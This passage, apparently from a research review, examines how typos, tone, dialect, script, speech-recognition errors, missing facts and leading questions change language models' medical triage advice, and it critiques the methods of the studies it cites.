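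### Whether the rewrites kept the facts

Changing capitals or spacing clearly preserves a message's meaning, but adding doubt may not. One OncQA patient wrote that she had developed a rash over the past few days. In the uncertain version, she writes that she thinks she has developed one but isn't sure. A doctor would probably treat both messages alike, though the second leaves some question about whether there is a rash.

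Some rewrites went much further. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used the same Llama model with almost the same instructions. One original message came from a woman on chemotherapy who felt lightheaded, almost passed out when she got up, and needed her husband to catch her. In the uncertain version, she thinks she "might have" almost passed out, suggests that it could be nothing, wonders about low blood pressure, and asks whether to drink some water. A doctor could reasonably read that as a milder event. In the colourful version, she asks whether she should head to the emergency room, which is itself a clue to how ill she feels.

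Uncertain rewrites in MedPerturb were about 60% longer than the originals, and colourful ones were more than 45% longer, which left room for new content. The rewrites in the earlier experiment added far fewer words, typically 7 for uncertain language and around 17 for colourful, so they probably changed the facts less often. But a few words can turn a definite symptom into a doubtful one. The largest effects in the table, for colourful and uncertain language, are therefore also the ones most likely to include a change in the facts.

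### The same changes shown to people

If a rewrite changes the facts, people with medical training should change their advice too. To test this, MedPerturb gave 800 texts to four models (GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Palmyra-Med 70B) and to 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. Three students answered the same yes-or-no questions about each text, and no student saw two versions of one case.

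The models hardly ever recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or referrals, while the students were far more willing to let patients look after themselves. To compare stability, the team used mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the altered one:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Here x is the yes-or-no answer to the original and y the answer to the altered version. The students scored higher than the models on nearly every comparison of gender and style, and the team concluded that models are more sensitive to these changes than people are.

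Mutual information is a poor measure of sensitivity here because it can't be high when the answers hardly vary. Suppose a model recommends managing at home in 2% of cases and never changes its answer. Its mutual information, using natural logarithms, is about 0.10. A student who recommends it in half the cases and changes the answer in one case out of ten, equally often in each direction, scores about 0.37. That is nearly four times higher, even though the student is less stable. Since the models in MedPerturb gave nearly constant answers on two of the three questions, their low scores may be weak evidence of sensitivity.

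Another result in the same paper suggests that colourful language strongly affected the students' answers. The majority of students agreed with the majority of models about self-management on 38% of the original cancer messages and 94% of the colourful versions. Nearly all the models already advised against self-management, so most of that rise must have come from students changing their answers. On the forum posts, agreement rose from 54% to 84%. Either the students responded to emotion much as a model might, or the colourful versions described sicker patients.

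Reformatting cases with AI changed the students' recommendations more than the models'. GPT-4 turned exam cases into simulated conversations, then summarized those conversations. With the summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and ordered about 20% fewer tests and referrals, while the models' overall advice hardly changed. The rewriting also altered facts. One original case described a 45-year-old man, but its summary omits his age and sex and adds that the patient has no known allergies. The students may therefore have been right to respond differently to the summaries.

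Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, ran a stronger comparison with ten practising physicians averaging 12 years' experience. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B, MedGemma 27B and the 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 on changes of gender and tone, but not typos. GPT-4o rewrote the messages. The researchers used the majority view of three physicians on the original message as the correct answer.

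On the unaltered messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen's by 15.9. MedGemma had the lowest starting accuracy, but none of the changes lowered it by more than 3.6 points.

Because some rewrites altered the facts, the team repeated the analysis on only those cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. Averaged over all the changes, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Llama lost 3.5, MedGemma lost 1.3 and Qwen lost 13.0. DeepSeek lost 12.5 points on whether the patient needed a visit and 19.5 on resources. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is weak evidence of their robustness because the team had selected the cases for their stability. The models' losses show that some models changed their advice on cases where most physicians saw no reason to, and that the size of the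 problem varies greatly between models.

The models in *Sense and Sensitivity* also tended to recommend more care than the physicians thought necessary, and altered wording often strengthened this tendency, whereas in the 2025 experiment it led to less care. The two experiments used different models and different rewriting, so it is hard to say why the results differed. Gourabathina and colleagues had warned in 2025 that they aimed to show that advice changes, not that it changes in any reliable direction. Nobody can yet predict whether an emotional message will make a given chatbot more or less cautious.

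### Tests that found little loss

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older kind of language model trained on medical text. They added typos, replaced words with others that sound the same (such as "decease" for "disease"), or removed words, each at three levels of severity. In 151 of 270 conditions (56%), performance improved or fell by less than 5%. In the rest it fell by more than 5%, and the team called 15 of these drops catastrophic, 12 of which involved the GPT model.

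The 270 conditions are not 270 separate experiments. The total appears to count several scores, such as accuracy and precision, for the same run. A breakdown by type of noise has 72 entries, which matches the number of distinct combinations of model, task, noise and severity. It gives these results:

| Change | Improved or stable | Fell by more than 5% | Catastrophic drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 15 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 0 |
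| Words that sound the same | 17 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 0 |
| Removed words | 8 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

Removing words did the most harm, as one would expect, since it can delete facts that typos and sound-alikes mostly leave in place.

The models judged the emotion in tweets, sorted abstracts of medical papers by disease, and answered questions about clinical notes. None of these tasks involved a patient asking for advice. An abstract about heart disease may mention the heart, arteries and blood pressure, so a model can still sort it correctly when typos garble several words. But a patient's message may mention an operation only once, so a single typo could make the model miss it.

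Typos and other noise can raise a model's score without improving its understanding of the text. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the official label "digestive system disease". The model chose "neoplasm", meaning an abnormal growth such as a cancer, which was sensible but counted as wrong. When noise obscured words such as "cancer", the model switched to the official label and its score went up.

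Joshi and colleagues probably found less damage because they asked a different kind of question. Even their mildest setting for typos, 10% of characters, was heavier than the 3% in the MIT experiment, so the amount of noise can't explain the difference. Whether a patient can safely stay at home is often a close call, so a small change in the message can tip the answer either way. The MIT results fit this account. The four models disagreed with each other most about managing at home, and altered wording also changed their advice most on that question.

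The choice of outcome matters at least as much. Joshi and colleagues compared average scores, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. If typos cause ten new errors and fix ten old ones, accuracy is unchanged, but the flip rate (the share of answers that change) is above zero. The MIT experiment also found no change in overall accuracy, so the two studies' results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both results are consistent with models that stay about as accurate on average but give some patients different advice because of how those patients write.

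Other studies also suggest that surface changes have modest effects. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) cites an earlier finding that PhenoBCBERT, a model that identifies signs of disease in text, stayed accurate after researchers replaced random letters in the relevant words. The paper attributes this partly to the model's use of word pieces and context. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes models including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 as somewhat resilient to shallow changes in a single exam question but far less resilient to misleading information added in a later turn. In *Green Shielding* (2026), adding a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety to exam questions affected GPT-4.1 mini less than changing the content or answer format did, though it still changed whether the model got some questions right.

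No one appears to have published a repeat of the typo and tone experiments on models released in 2026. *Sense and Sensitivity* came out in September 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025, and *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), which treats "diabetees" as an example of a harmless misspelling, tested models as old as GPT-3.5. The closest work on newer systems is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). It rewrote triage cases as natural patient messages, under a rule that no fact could be added or removed, and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models. But each rewrite changed the whole style of the message, so the study can't isolate the effect of a typo or an anxious tone. Newer models may well be less affected by typos and tone, but this has not been shown, and the differences between models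 in *Sense and Sensitivity* are a good reason not to assume it.

### Errors from speech recognition

Patients who speak to a health service instead of typing face a different source of error. Speech-recognition software turns their words into text, and the language model sees only the transcript. Developers usually judge this software by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words the patient said. All errors count equally. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "there is some extra bleeding" becoming "there isn't some extra bleeding". One wrong word out of five gives an error rate of 20%. Writing "sum" for "some" would also have given 20%, but would not have misled any clinician.

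Ellis and colleagues studied 21 real follow-up calls with patients after cataract surgery and 21 mock consultations with a general practitioner. An AI agent from Ufonia, the company that employs most of the authors, conducted the cataract calls. Google's Chirp software transcribed the calls, and Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed the consultations. Two clinicians compared 298 patient remarks with their faulty transcripts and judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. They agreed on 79% of the remarks before settling their differences. Most of their disagreements were about whether an error had no effect or a minimal one.

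Most of the errors made no clinical difference, but this doesn't show how often live calls go wrong, because the researchers excluded remarks that the software transcribed perfectly and deliberately included some with high error rates. Word error rate and measures that compare the meaning of two texts were both poorly related to the clinicians' judgements, so software with a lower error rate is not necessarily safer for patients.

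The dangerous errors are often in small words and units. *Beyond WER* (2026) pairs clean transcripts with versions distorted by noise. In one pair, a patient who can climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before getting breathless can manage only three or four steps in the distorted version, which could lead to over-triage. In another, severe pain lasting two hours becomes pain lasting two days, which could make an emergency look less urgent.

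Errors like these change the facts, and they may be harder to catch than typos. "Yesteday" is clearly a mistake, and a model can usually work out what the patient meant. But if the woman with chest pain said she had her knee replaced three weeks ago and the software wrote "three years ago", the sentence would still make sense, and nothing in it would prompt the model to check it.

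## The same case told in a patient's own voice, dialect or language

Adding typos or exclamation marks leaves most of a message as it was. When people describe an illness at length, much more changes, including the order of events, the vocabulary, and how much they say about work, money and family. The woman with the new knee might have written this longer message, which is also invented:

> 3 wks off work already since they replaced my left knee and at 58 female nobody is going to hold my job forever. since yesterday ive had a stabbing pain on the right side of my chest when i breath in and im a bit puffed going up stairs. no temp no cough, havent knocked it or anything. last time i went to emergency it took us a year to pay it off. can this wait for my dr or not

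The clinical facts are the same as in the vignette, and she should still go to an emergency department now. But she mentions the operation as the reason she is off work, and a model has to pick it out from her worries about money.

### One thousand exam cases in three voices

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, tested models on whole accounts like this. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, retell each of 1,000 MedQA cases in three versions. The clinical version reads like a doctor's write-up. In the socioeconomic version, the patient talks about money and work. In the cultural version, the patient talks about family and tradition, and often describes symptoms through metaphor.

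A separate model call then checked that every fact in the original appeared in each retelling, and the team regenerated any that failed. Three physicians also read the retellings of 100 cases and found no missing or altered facts. This is a better check than most rewriting experiments have. However, it looked for losses and changes, and the patient accounts also contained a lot of new material:

| Version | Average length | Gives age as a number | Adds a clinically relevant detail | Average accuracy |
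|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 117 words | 99.9% | 22.6% | 63.5% |
| Socioeconomic | 261 words | 50.7% | 85.9% | 54.6% |
| Cultural | 301 words | 52.1% | 79.3% | 53.1% |

Relevant details, such as a home remedy, are those that a larger Gemini model judged could change the diagnosis or treatment. Two other judge models gave different counts, but both also found far more additions in the patient accounts than in the clinical ones.

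The accuracy figures are averages over 12 open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, two of which were trained further on medical text. Each model chose one of the exam's four options. Their average error rate rose from 36.5% on the clinical versions to 46.2% on the patient accounts, an increase of 9.6 points (95% interval 8.2 to 11.0). All 12 models did worse in both patient voices, and the cultural voice was harder for 10 of them.

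Larger models were generally more accurate but lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. Mistral Small 24B, the largest, scored 61.8% on the cultural versions, below Llama 3.2 3B's 66.8% on the clinical ones. With only 12 models, the study could have missed a modest benefit from size. Medical training did not prevent the loss either. MedGemma 4B's accuracy fell 15.3 points from the clinical version to the patient voice it handled worse, the second-largest drop of any model.

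### A dementia case and its possible explanations

In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has, over eight months, become rude to customers, muddled his accounts, started to lose words and accused a customer of using black magic on the shop. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia, which tends to affect behaviour and language early on. The most tempting wrong answer is Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. The original vignette rules out hallucinations, and in the cultural version the man says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there."

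Singh and colleagues report answers from 11 models, leaving out a medical model that often failed to follow instructions in other parts of the study. On the clinical version, eight chose Pick's disease and three chose Lewy body dementia. On the cultural version, two chose Pick's disease, eight chose Lewy body dementia and one chose Huntington's disease. The team concludes that the models treated the metaphor about spirits as a symptom, even though the man was denying it.

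The socioeconomic version casts doubt on this explanation, although the metaphor may still have misled some models. This version doesn't mention phantoms or spirits, and the shopkeeper says he "ain't seeing things". The generator also accidentally pasted the whole original vignette at the end, including its statement that he has no hallucinations. Yet the models made the same error, and their answers split exactly as before, with eight for Lewy body dementia and two for Pick's disease.

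The clinical version may also have made the case easier. It describes the man's rudeness as "social disinhibition" and his money troubles as "executive dysfunction", both textbook terms for symptoms of frontotemporal dementia. Neither term appears in the original vignette, so the retelling supplied part of the diagnosis. The models answered with a single letter, so their answers don't show which explanation is right.

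This could also affect the overall result, because the experiment compared patient accounts with the clinical retellings, not with the original exam text. If Gemini often turned plain observations into diagnostic terms, part of the 9.6-point gap comes from the help those terms gave the models. Running the same models on the original vignettes would show how large that part is.

### Length, age and added details

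Singh and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap.

Length seems to matter little. The gap was 9.4 points for the shorter half of the patient accounts and 9.8 for the longer half. But even the shorter half were probably longer than most clinical versions, so this doesn't rule out that models do worse on any long account.

About half the patient accounts don't give the age in figures, although they may put it in words or imply it. This explains a small part of the gap. In the 299 cases where both patient accounts gave the age in figures, the gap was 8.5 points.

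Added clinical details don't seem to explain the gap either. In the 344 cases where neither patient account added more than one relevant detail, the gap was 9.4 points, almost the same as overall. In the 106 cases that met both the age and added-detail restrictions, it was 6.5 points (interval 2.6 to 10.5). This is the cleanest comparison, and it still shows a loss, though perhaps a smaller one.

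The shopkeeper's story was one of 84 socioeconomic accounts that contained the entire original vignette. Models did 6.8 points worse on these than on the clinical versions, compared with 8.9 points worse across all socioeconomic accounts. The models seem to have been distracted by the rest of the story. Missing facts or trouble understanding lay vocabulary can't explain the loss, since the same facts were there in exam prose. However, the 84 cases were not a random sample and, as with the other accounts, the clinical retelling may have been easier than the original.

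The study did not control for generation temperature, which was 0.25 for the clinical versions and 0.90 for the patient accounts. A higher temperature makes the wording more random. The clinical versions were also in the third person and the patient accounts in the first. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that to isolate the effect of voice, they would need a neutral paraphrase of each case at the higher temperature and a matching length. They therefore claim only that models are sensitive to these particular retellings.

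The retellings may also not sound much like patients. In the cultural version of the dementia case, the names of things "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket", which a shopkeeper seems unlikely to type. The physicians rated the cultural versions the least realistic, at 4.19 out of 5 against 4.89 for the clinical ones, although they agreed very little on these scores. Nobody from the communities the voices were meant to suggest reviewed the retellings.

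The study tested only models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, a range too narrow to predict how a frontier model would do. It is good evidence that small open models, of the kind a hospital might run on its own computers, do worse on long personal accounts. It is weaker evidence about why. However, the models recovered about half the loss when they first rewrote the account as a vignette, so some of the loss must come from how they handled the text.

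### Rambling accounts

*From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* varied the amount of rambling, or noise, in a patient's account. It took sets of symptoms from a public list that links them to diseases and used a language model to write three first-person descriptions of each set, one with no noise, one with medium noise and one with heavy noise. This produced 3,600 triplets. In the psoriasis example, the version without noise describes sensitive skin and dented nails in three sentences. The noisier versions add digressions about a childhood sunburn, a new scarf and a cat called Whiskers.

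The team trained three older models, BERT, ClinicalBERT and Flan-T5, to name the disease from clean descriptions, then tested them on all three levels:

| Noise in the description | BERT | ClinicalBERT | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Medium | 86.7% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| Heavy | 79.2% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

All three models did worse on noisy accounts, but ClinicalBERT did slightly better with heavy noise than with medium. The paper doesn't give the size of the test set, but all nine percentages would fit a set of 240 descriptions. If that is the size, ClinicalBERT's improvement amounts to six descriptions and could be chance.

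The noise also changed the medical facts. In the psoriasis example, the heavy version adds terrible itching, hives from a scarf and a remark about pollen. A doctor might well suspect an allergy from these details, so a model that did the same would not just have been confused by the rambling. Average accuracy across the three models fell from 97.8% to 84.2%, but it's impossible to tell from the study how much of this drop was due to the style.

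The study demonstrates distribution shift clearly enough, since models trained only on tidy descriptions became less accurate on untidy ones. It is weak evidence about today's chatbots, which are far larger and have been trained on a great deal of rambling text.

### Everyday wording in 15 languages

Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, found that everyday wording barely reduced model performance. CLINIC contains 28,800 medical test items in 15 languages, based on public health information from the US National Library of Medicine and the Food and Drug Administration. One of its 18 tasks rewords factual multiple-choice questions in lay language while keeping the clinical intent. The team tested 13 models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

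Rewording lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point for any model in any group of languages. The differences between languages were usually much larger. On the original wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% in what the team calls high-resource languages, such as English, Spanish and Hindi, which have plenty of text for training. It scored 61% in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, and 45% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. Lay wording changed none of these scores by more than a point. Ghosh and colleagues describe the commercial models as declining on colloquial questions in less-resourced languages, but these models also did worse in those languages on formal questions.

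A version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 doesn't follow this pattern. It scored 86% in the low-resource languages and 80% in the high-resource ones. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that it is exceptionally robust to colloquial questions, but it also scored 86% before the rewording, so the result has nothing to do with colloquial language and may just be an error. Some of the gap between languages could also come from the test itself, because GPT-4o produced the questions in each language and the human checks did not fully cover every language.

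Three models appear, at least by name, in both CLINIC and the experiment with the three voices. On the socioeconomic and cultural accounts, Llama 3.2 3B lost 14.3 points, Phi-4 mini lost 8.0 and OpenBioLLM 8B lost 7.2, but none lost more than one point on CLINIC's reworded questions. The difference probably comes from the texts. CLINIC's questions are short and factual, with no life story around them, so rewording them changes little except the vocabulary. The results suggest that everyday medical words do little harm by themselves, and that models have more trouble finding the relevant facts in a long personal account.

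CLINIC compares only average accuracy, however, which can hide changes in individual answers, as it did in the typo experiments.

### Dialects of English and Nigerian Pidgin

Most of the evidence on dialect comes from general tests. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote questions from three public datasets in several non-standard dialects of English, and average accuracy fell. Some of the steepest drops were in Singaporean English and African American English, which lowered accuracy on questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English by 7 to 20 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Those figures exaggerate the effect because they leave out questions that the model got wrong in standard English but might have got right in dialect.

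Singaporean English, the dialect least predictable to a language model, also had the largest drops in performance. This fits the probe experiments, in which less predictable registers caused larger drops. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) also reports lower accuracy for African American English on MMLU, but only a slight decline on another reasoning test. Neither study tested medical advice to patients, so their results only suggest what might happen there.

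Dialect can also change a model's answer even when the model understands the message perfectly, because the model may respond to what it infers about the writer. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) describes a way to build prompts for studying this. GPT-5 nano translated short phrases literally into African American Vernacular English, under instructions not to add, remove or rephrase anything. The healthcare prompts combine a symptom, its duration and a question about seeking care. They are built from only 210 phrases, so a reviewer can check every phrase for changes in meaning, which would be much harder with 1,000 free retellings.

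Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, ran a small test of two models in Nigeria. They wrote 20 medical cases in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English, and asked the models to choose between COVID-19, another pneumonia and no disease. Llama 3.1 8B was right 80% of the time in standard English, 65% in Pidgin and 60% in Yoruba-inflected English. N-ATLAS, an open model built for Nigerian languages, scored 85%, 55% and 75% in the same order.

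The study justifies running a larger test, but not much more. Each of its 20 cases is worth five percentage points, so Llama's loss of three cases in Pidgin could easily be chance. The N-ATLAS result is more striking because the model changed its diagnosis in 10 of the 20 Pidgin cases. Gabriel and Yusuf suspect that it learned from formal, broadcast-style Pidgin rather than the kind people speak in clinics, but they didn't test this. They also don't report an independent check that the three versions of each case contained the same facts.

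### Indian languages in Latin letters

Many people type Hindi or Telugu in Latin letters, often with English words mixed in. Spelling isn't standardised, so the same word can appear in several forms. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, review research on mixed-language text and conclude that such text makes models' answers less factual and their safety behaviour less reliable. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a general benchmark of Latin-script text that mixes Indian languages with English, reports that models built for India improve on Indian scripts but still fail on Latin-script input.

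The best medical evidence comes from *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which used 3,153 real WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian charity for mothers and newborns. The messages were in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi or Nepali. More than four in five of the Hindi messages and nearly three in four of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters, so a test using only native scripts would have missed most of what these patients write. Human annotators labelled each message an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell, and the study tested whether eight models chose the same label.

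The team scored the models with weighted F1, which combines two rates for each label. Precision (P) is the share of messages given a label that deserved it, and recall (R) is the share of messages deserving a label that got it:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Weighted F1 averages this over the three labels, giving common labels more weight. The five strongest models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 1 to 8 points lower on Latin-script messages than on native-script ones. The gap was largest in Nepali, where it reached 24 points for one model. Sarvam-M, which its developers optimised for Indian languages, lost nearly 7 points.

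Different people wrote the two groups of messages, perhaps about different problems, so the team also ran a controlled comparison. They took 453 prompts about possible emergencies from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations about health, and had GPT-4o translate each into all six languages in both scripts. Latin script still lowered the score by an average of 5.4 points.

Converting the real messages gave a similar result. When GPT-4o rewrote Latin-script messages in their native scripts, Qwen3 80B's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, almost level with its 78.2 on messages that people wrote in those scripts. GPT-4o's own score rose from 75.9 to 80.1. Most of the gap therefore came from how the messages were written, not from the illnesses they described. GPT-4o may also have corrected spelling during the conversion, so the script may not be the whole cause.

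### Weak language support and the effect of script

A model may do badly on Latin-script Kannada because its Kannada is poor in any script, because it fails to recognise Kannada in Latin letters, or because it interprets the message correctly but still chooses the wrong label. To separate these possibilities, Khullar and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the reasoning that Qwen3 32B wrote before each answer showed a correct interpretation of the message.

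On the translated HealthBench prompts, Qwen3 had understood the message in 92% of its errors on Latin-script Hindi but only about 31% of those on Kannada and Telugu. The pattern was less clear on real messages. For Punjabi, the share of errors in which the model had adequately understood the message fell from 82% on the HealthBench prompts to 47% on real messages, which suggests that clean translations make Latin-script writing seem easier to understand than it is.

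The team then kept only the prompts that Qwen3 seemed to have understood in both scripts. The total loss, compared with English, splits into a part for language and a part for script:

(English − native script) + (native script − Latin script)

= (74.7 − 74.8) + (74.8 − 70.9)

= −0.1 + 3.9

Among these prompts, using an Indian language or Nepali did not lower performance, but using Latin letters lowered it by almost 4 points. The team had removed the cases where Qwen3 failed to understand, so this result doesn't show that support for these languages is generally good. It suggests that Latin script can affect the label even when the model has understood the content. The evidence depends on one model's written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that determined its answer, and on another model's assessment of that reasoning.

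The kinds of error matter as much as their number. These figures average four of the strongest models on the real messages:

| Correct label | Label the models chose | Native script | Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Too vague to tell | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
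| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Too vague to tell | 12.8% | 25.2% |

Most of the errors were on routine questions that the models labelled too vague. One user asked, in Latin-script Hindi, what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month. GPT-4o recognised this as a general inquiry but still labelled it too vague. If the label leads to a follow-up question, the user loses some time but may still get good advice.

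Emergency detection hardly changed. Models were less likely to label an emergency as routine when it was written in Latin script, but more likely to label it as too vague, which could delay care. Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the charity. The calculation applies an average penalty of 8.6% to the 56% of messages in Latin script, and in effect assumes that each of the 41 million people the charity has reached sends one message for a model to sort. It also treats all errors alike, though a needless follow-up question is much less serious than a missed emergency. The models mislabelled about a third of emergencies in either script. They did little better in English, labelling 68.1% correctly.

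## Missing facts, false assumptions and conversation with real users

Unlike a typo or a dialect word, a missing or mistaken fact makes the message itself point towards worse advice, so a model can do harm without misreading a word. The version of the chest-pain message that leaves out the knee operation is one example. In another, also invented, the facts are all there but the patient has already settled on a cause:

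> hi sorry to bother anyone. ive pulled a muscle on the right side of my chest. since yesterday its been stabbing when i breath in and im a bit puffed going up stairs. no temp no cough, havent knocked it or anything. im 58 female, had my left knee replaced 3 wks ago. what stretches will help

A list of stretches would answer her question and could cost her life. A good reply tells her that this may not be a muscle at all and that she should go to an emergency department now.Missing and mistaken facts make a model's errors harder to interpret. Let D be the accuracy of a careful doctor and M the accuracy of a model. The gap between what a doctor would advise with all the facts and what the model advises from the message has two parts:

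D(full case) − M(message)

= [D(full case) − D(message)] + [D(message) − M(message)]

The bracket containing only D is the loss caused by the missing information, and the bracket containing M is the loss caused by the model. To separate them, researchers need doctors' answers to the same flawed messages. Studies built on exam questions generally lack these answers, while studies of forum posts come closer because a doctor replied to each post.

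### Omitted facts and confident opinions

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B. They used GPT-4o to delete one kind of information at a time from 1,046 MedQA questions and from the harder MedBullets cases. The six kinds were demographic details, the history of the current complaint, past history, examination findings, test results, and anything else, such as who came with the patient.

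On MedQA, the models lost the most accuracy without examination findings or test results, and little without demographic details. On MedBullets, they lost the most without the history of the complaint. The commercial models were more accurate than the open ones but lost more accuracy when key details were missing, perhaps because the open models had less to lose.

Patients at home rarely have examination findings, so the MedBullets result is probably closer to what happens in a chat. But a ranking averaged over many cases can obscure how much one fact matters in a single case. Past history ranked fourth or lower among the six kinds of information on both sets of questions, yet the knee operation, which is part of past history, determines what the woman with chest pain should do.

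The models also had to choose from the listed options, so they couldn't ask for the missing information. No doctors answered the shortened questions, so it is unclear how much of the drops in accuracy came from the missing information itself and how much, if any, from failures by the models.

Lim and colleagues also tested whether a confident opinion could mislead the models. They added a sentence to each question saying that other physicians had ruled out the correct answer. They varied whether the claim was firm or hedged with "might", whether the physicians were experienced or novices, and whether the prompt described the model as a medical expert or an assistant. Firm wording misled the models most, and experienced physicians misled them more than novices did. GPT-4o was the most easily misled, while the performance of the models built on Llama 3 changed little and occasionally improved.

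The team suspects that commercial models are more easily misled because their developers train them more heavily to give answers users prefer. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare any model before and after such training.

The wording of the prompts is another possible explanation. At least some of them followed the false claim with an instruction to "choose the correct answer accordingly". A model that accepted the claim was therefore partly following instructions, which stronger models tend to do more closely. The paper's supplement also lists the firm phrase "ruled out" under the hedged condition, which contradicts the description of the method but may be a labelling mistake. Finally, the opinion came from doctors, whose views are real evidence, while a patient is more likely to pass on a suggestion from a sister or a website.

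### Leading questions

Patients can also influence an answer without stating anything false, by asking whether a treatment works or whether it doesn't. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 6,614 pairs of questions and eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Both questions in a pair covered the same treatment and condition, but one was framed positively ("How effective is X for Y?") and the other negatively ("How ineffective is X for Y?"). Some pairs also mentioned the opinion of a friend, a doctor or another AI.

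The model received the same summaries of the relevant clinical trials with both questions in a pair, so both answers should have reached the same conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each answer by whether it described the outcome as higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or as uncertain. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, the team also asked each positive question twice and compared the two answers.

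| Questions | Agreement when the positive question was repeated | Agreement between positive and negative questions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions in technical language | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |
| Four-turn conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
| Plain-language questions | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 |

The models contradicted themselves nearly a quarter of the time even when the question was identical. Changing the framing raised that rate by only about 4 percentage points, so chance variation is a larger source of contradictory answers for patients than the framing of their questions.

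The effect was larger in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view. By the fourth turn, the user was thanking the model for its advice and saying they had decided to take or avoid the treatment. For most models the gap grew as the conversation went on, though GPT-5.1 seemed to be an exception.

Part of the gap may be legitimate. In one pair, the first question is whether any studies show that a treatment is good, and the second is whether any show that it is harmful. Accurate answers could emphasise different trials. The judging model checked for one specified outcome, which should limit this problem but can't remove it.

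Yun and colleagues expected plain language to make models easier to sway, but found no evidence that it did. This agrees with the CLINIC results in 15 languages, where everyday wording barely affected accuracy. However, the test was mild, because it changed only the names of treatments and conditions, and the models could base their answers on the trial summaries with either wording. One rewrite also removed medical detail, turning "uterine carcinosarcoma", a rare and aggressive tumour, into "womb cancer".

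### False assumptions in real questions

Some patients ask questions that rest on a false assumption. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) selected 1,103 such questions from 33,090 r/AskDocs posts and doctors' replies in the MedRedQA dataset. They used GPT-5 to summarise the question each patient asked and, separately, the question the doctor's reply seemed to answer. If the two differed substantially, the doctor had probably redirected the patient. GPT-5 then listed the assumptions that the doctor had corrected.

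A physician checked 300 of the selected posts and found only 7 that didn't belong. The same physician checked 60 posts that GPT-5 had not selected and found one missed case. At that rate, GPT-5 would have missed more than 500 cases across all the posts it did not select. The dataset is therefore a good collection of mistaken questions, but it can't be used to count how often patients ask them.

In one example, adapted from a real post, a person whose smart ring has recorded a resting heart rate of 20 beats per minute asks whether to see a doctor for chest tests. The doctor replies that the reading must be wrong, because anyone with that heart rate would be unresponsive. In another, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asks how to remove a splinter after stubbing her toe, which is now red. People with diabetes can develop serious foot infections quickly, so the physicians judged that she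 needed emergency care.

Five models answered 100 of the questions. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply corrected at least one false assumption and whether it still gave the patient what they had asked for. For the second judgement, physicians wrote a specific test for each question, such as whether the reply described how to remove a splinter. On a sample of replies, GPT-5's judgements matched those of two physicians 93% of the time.

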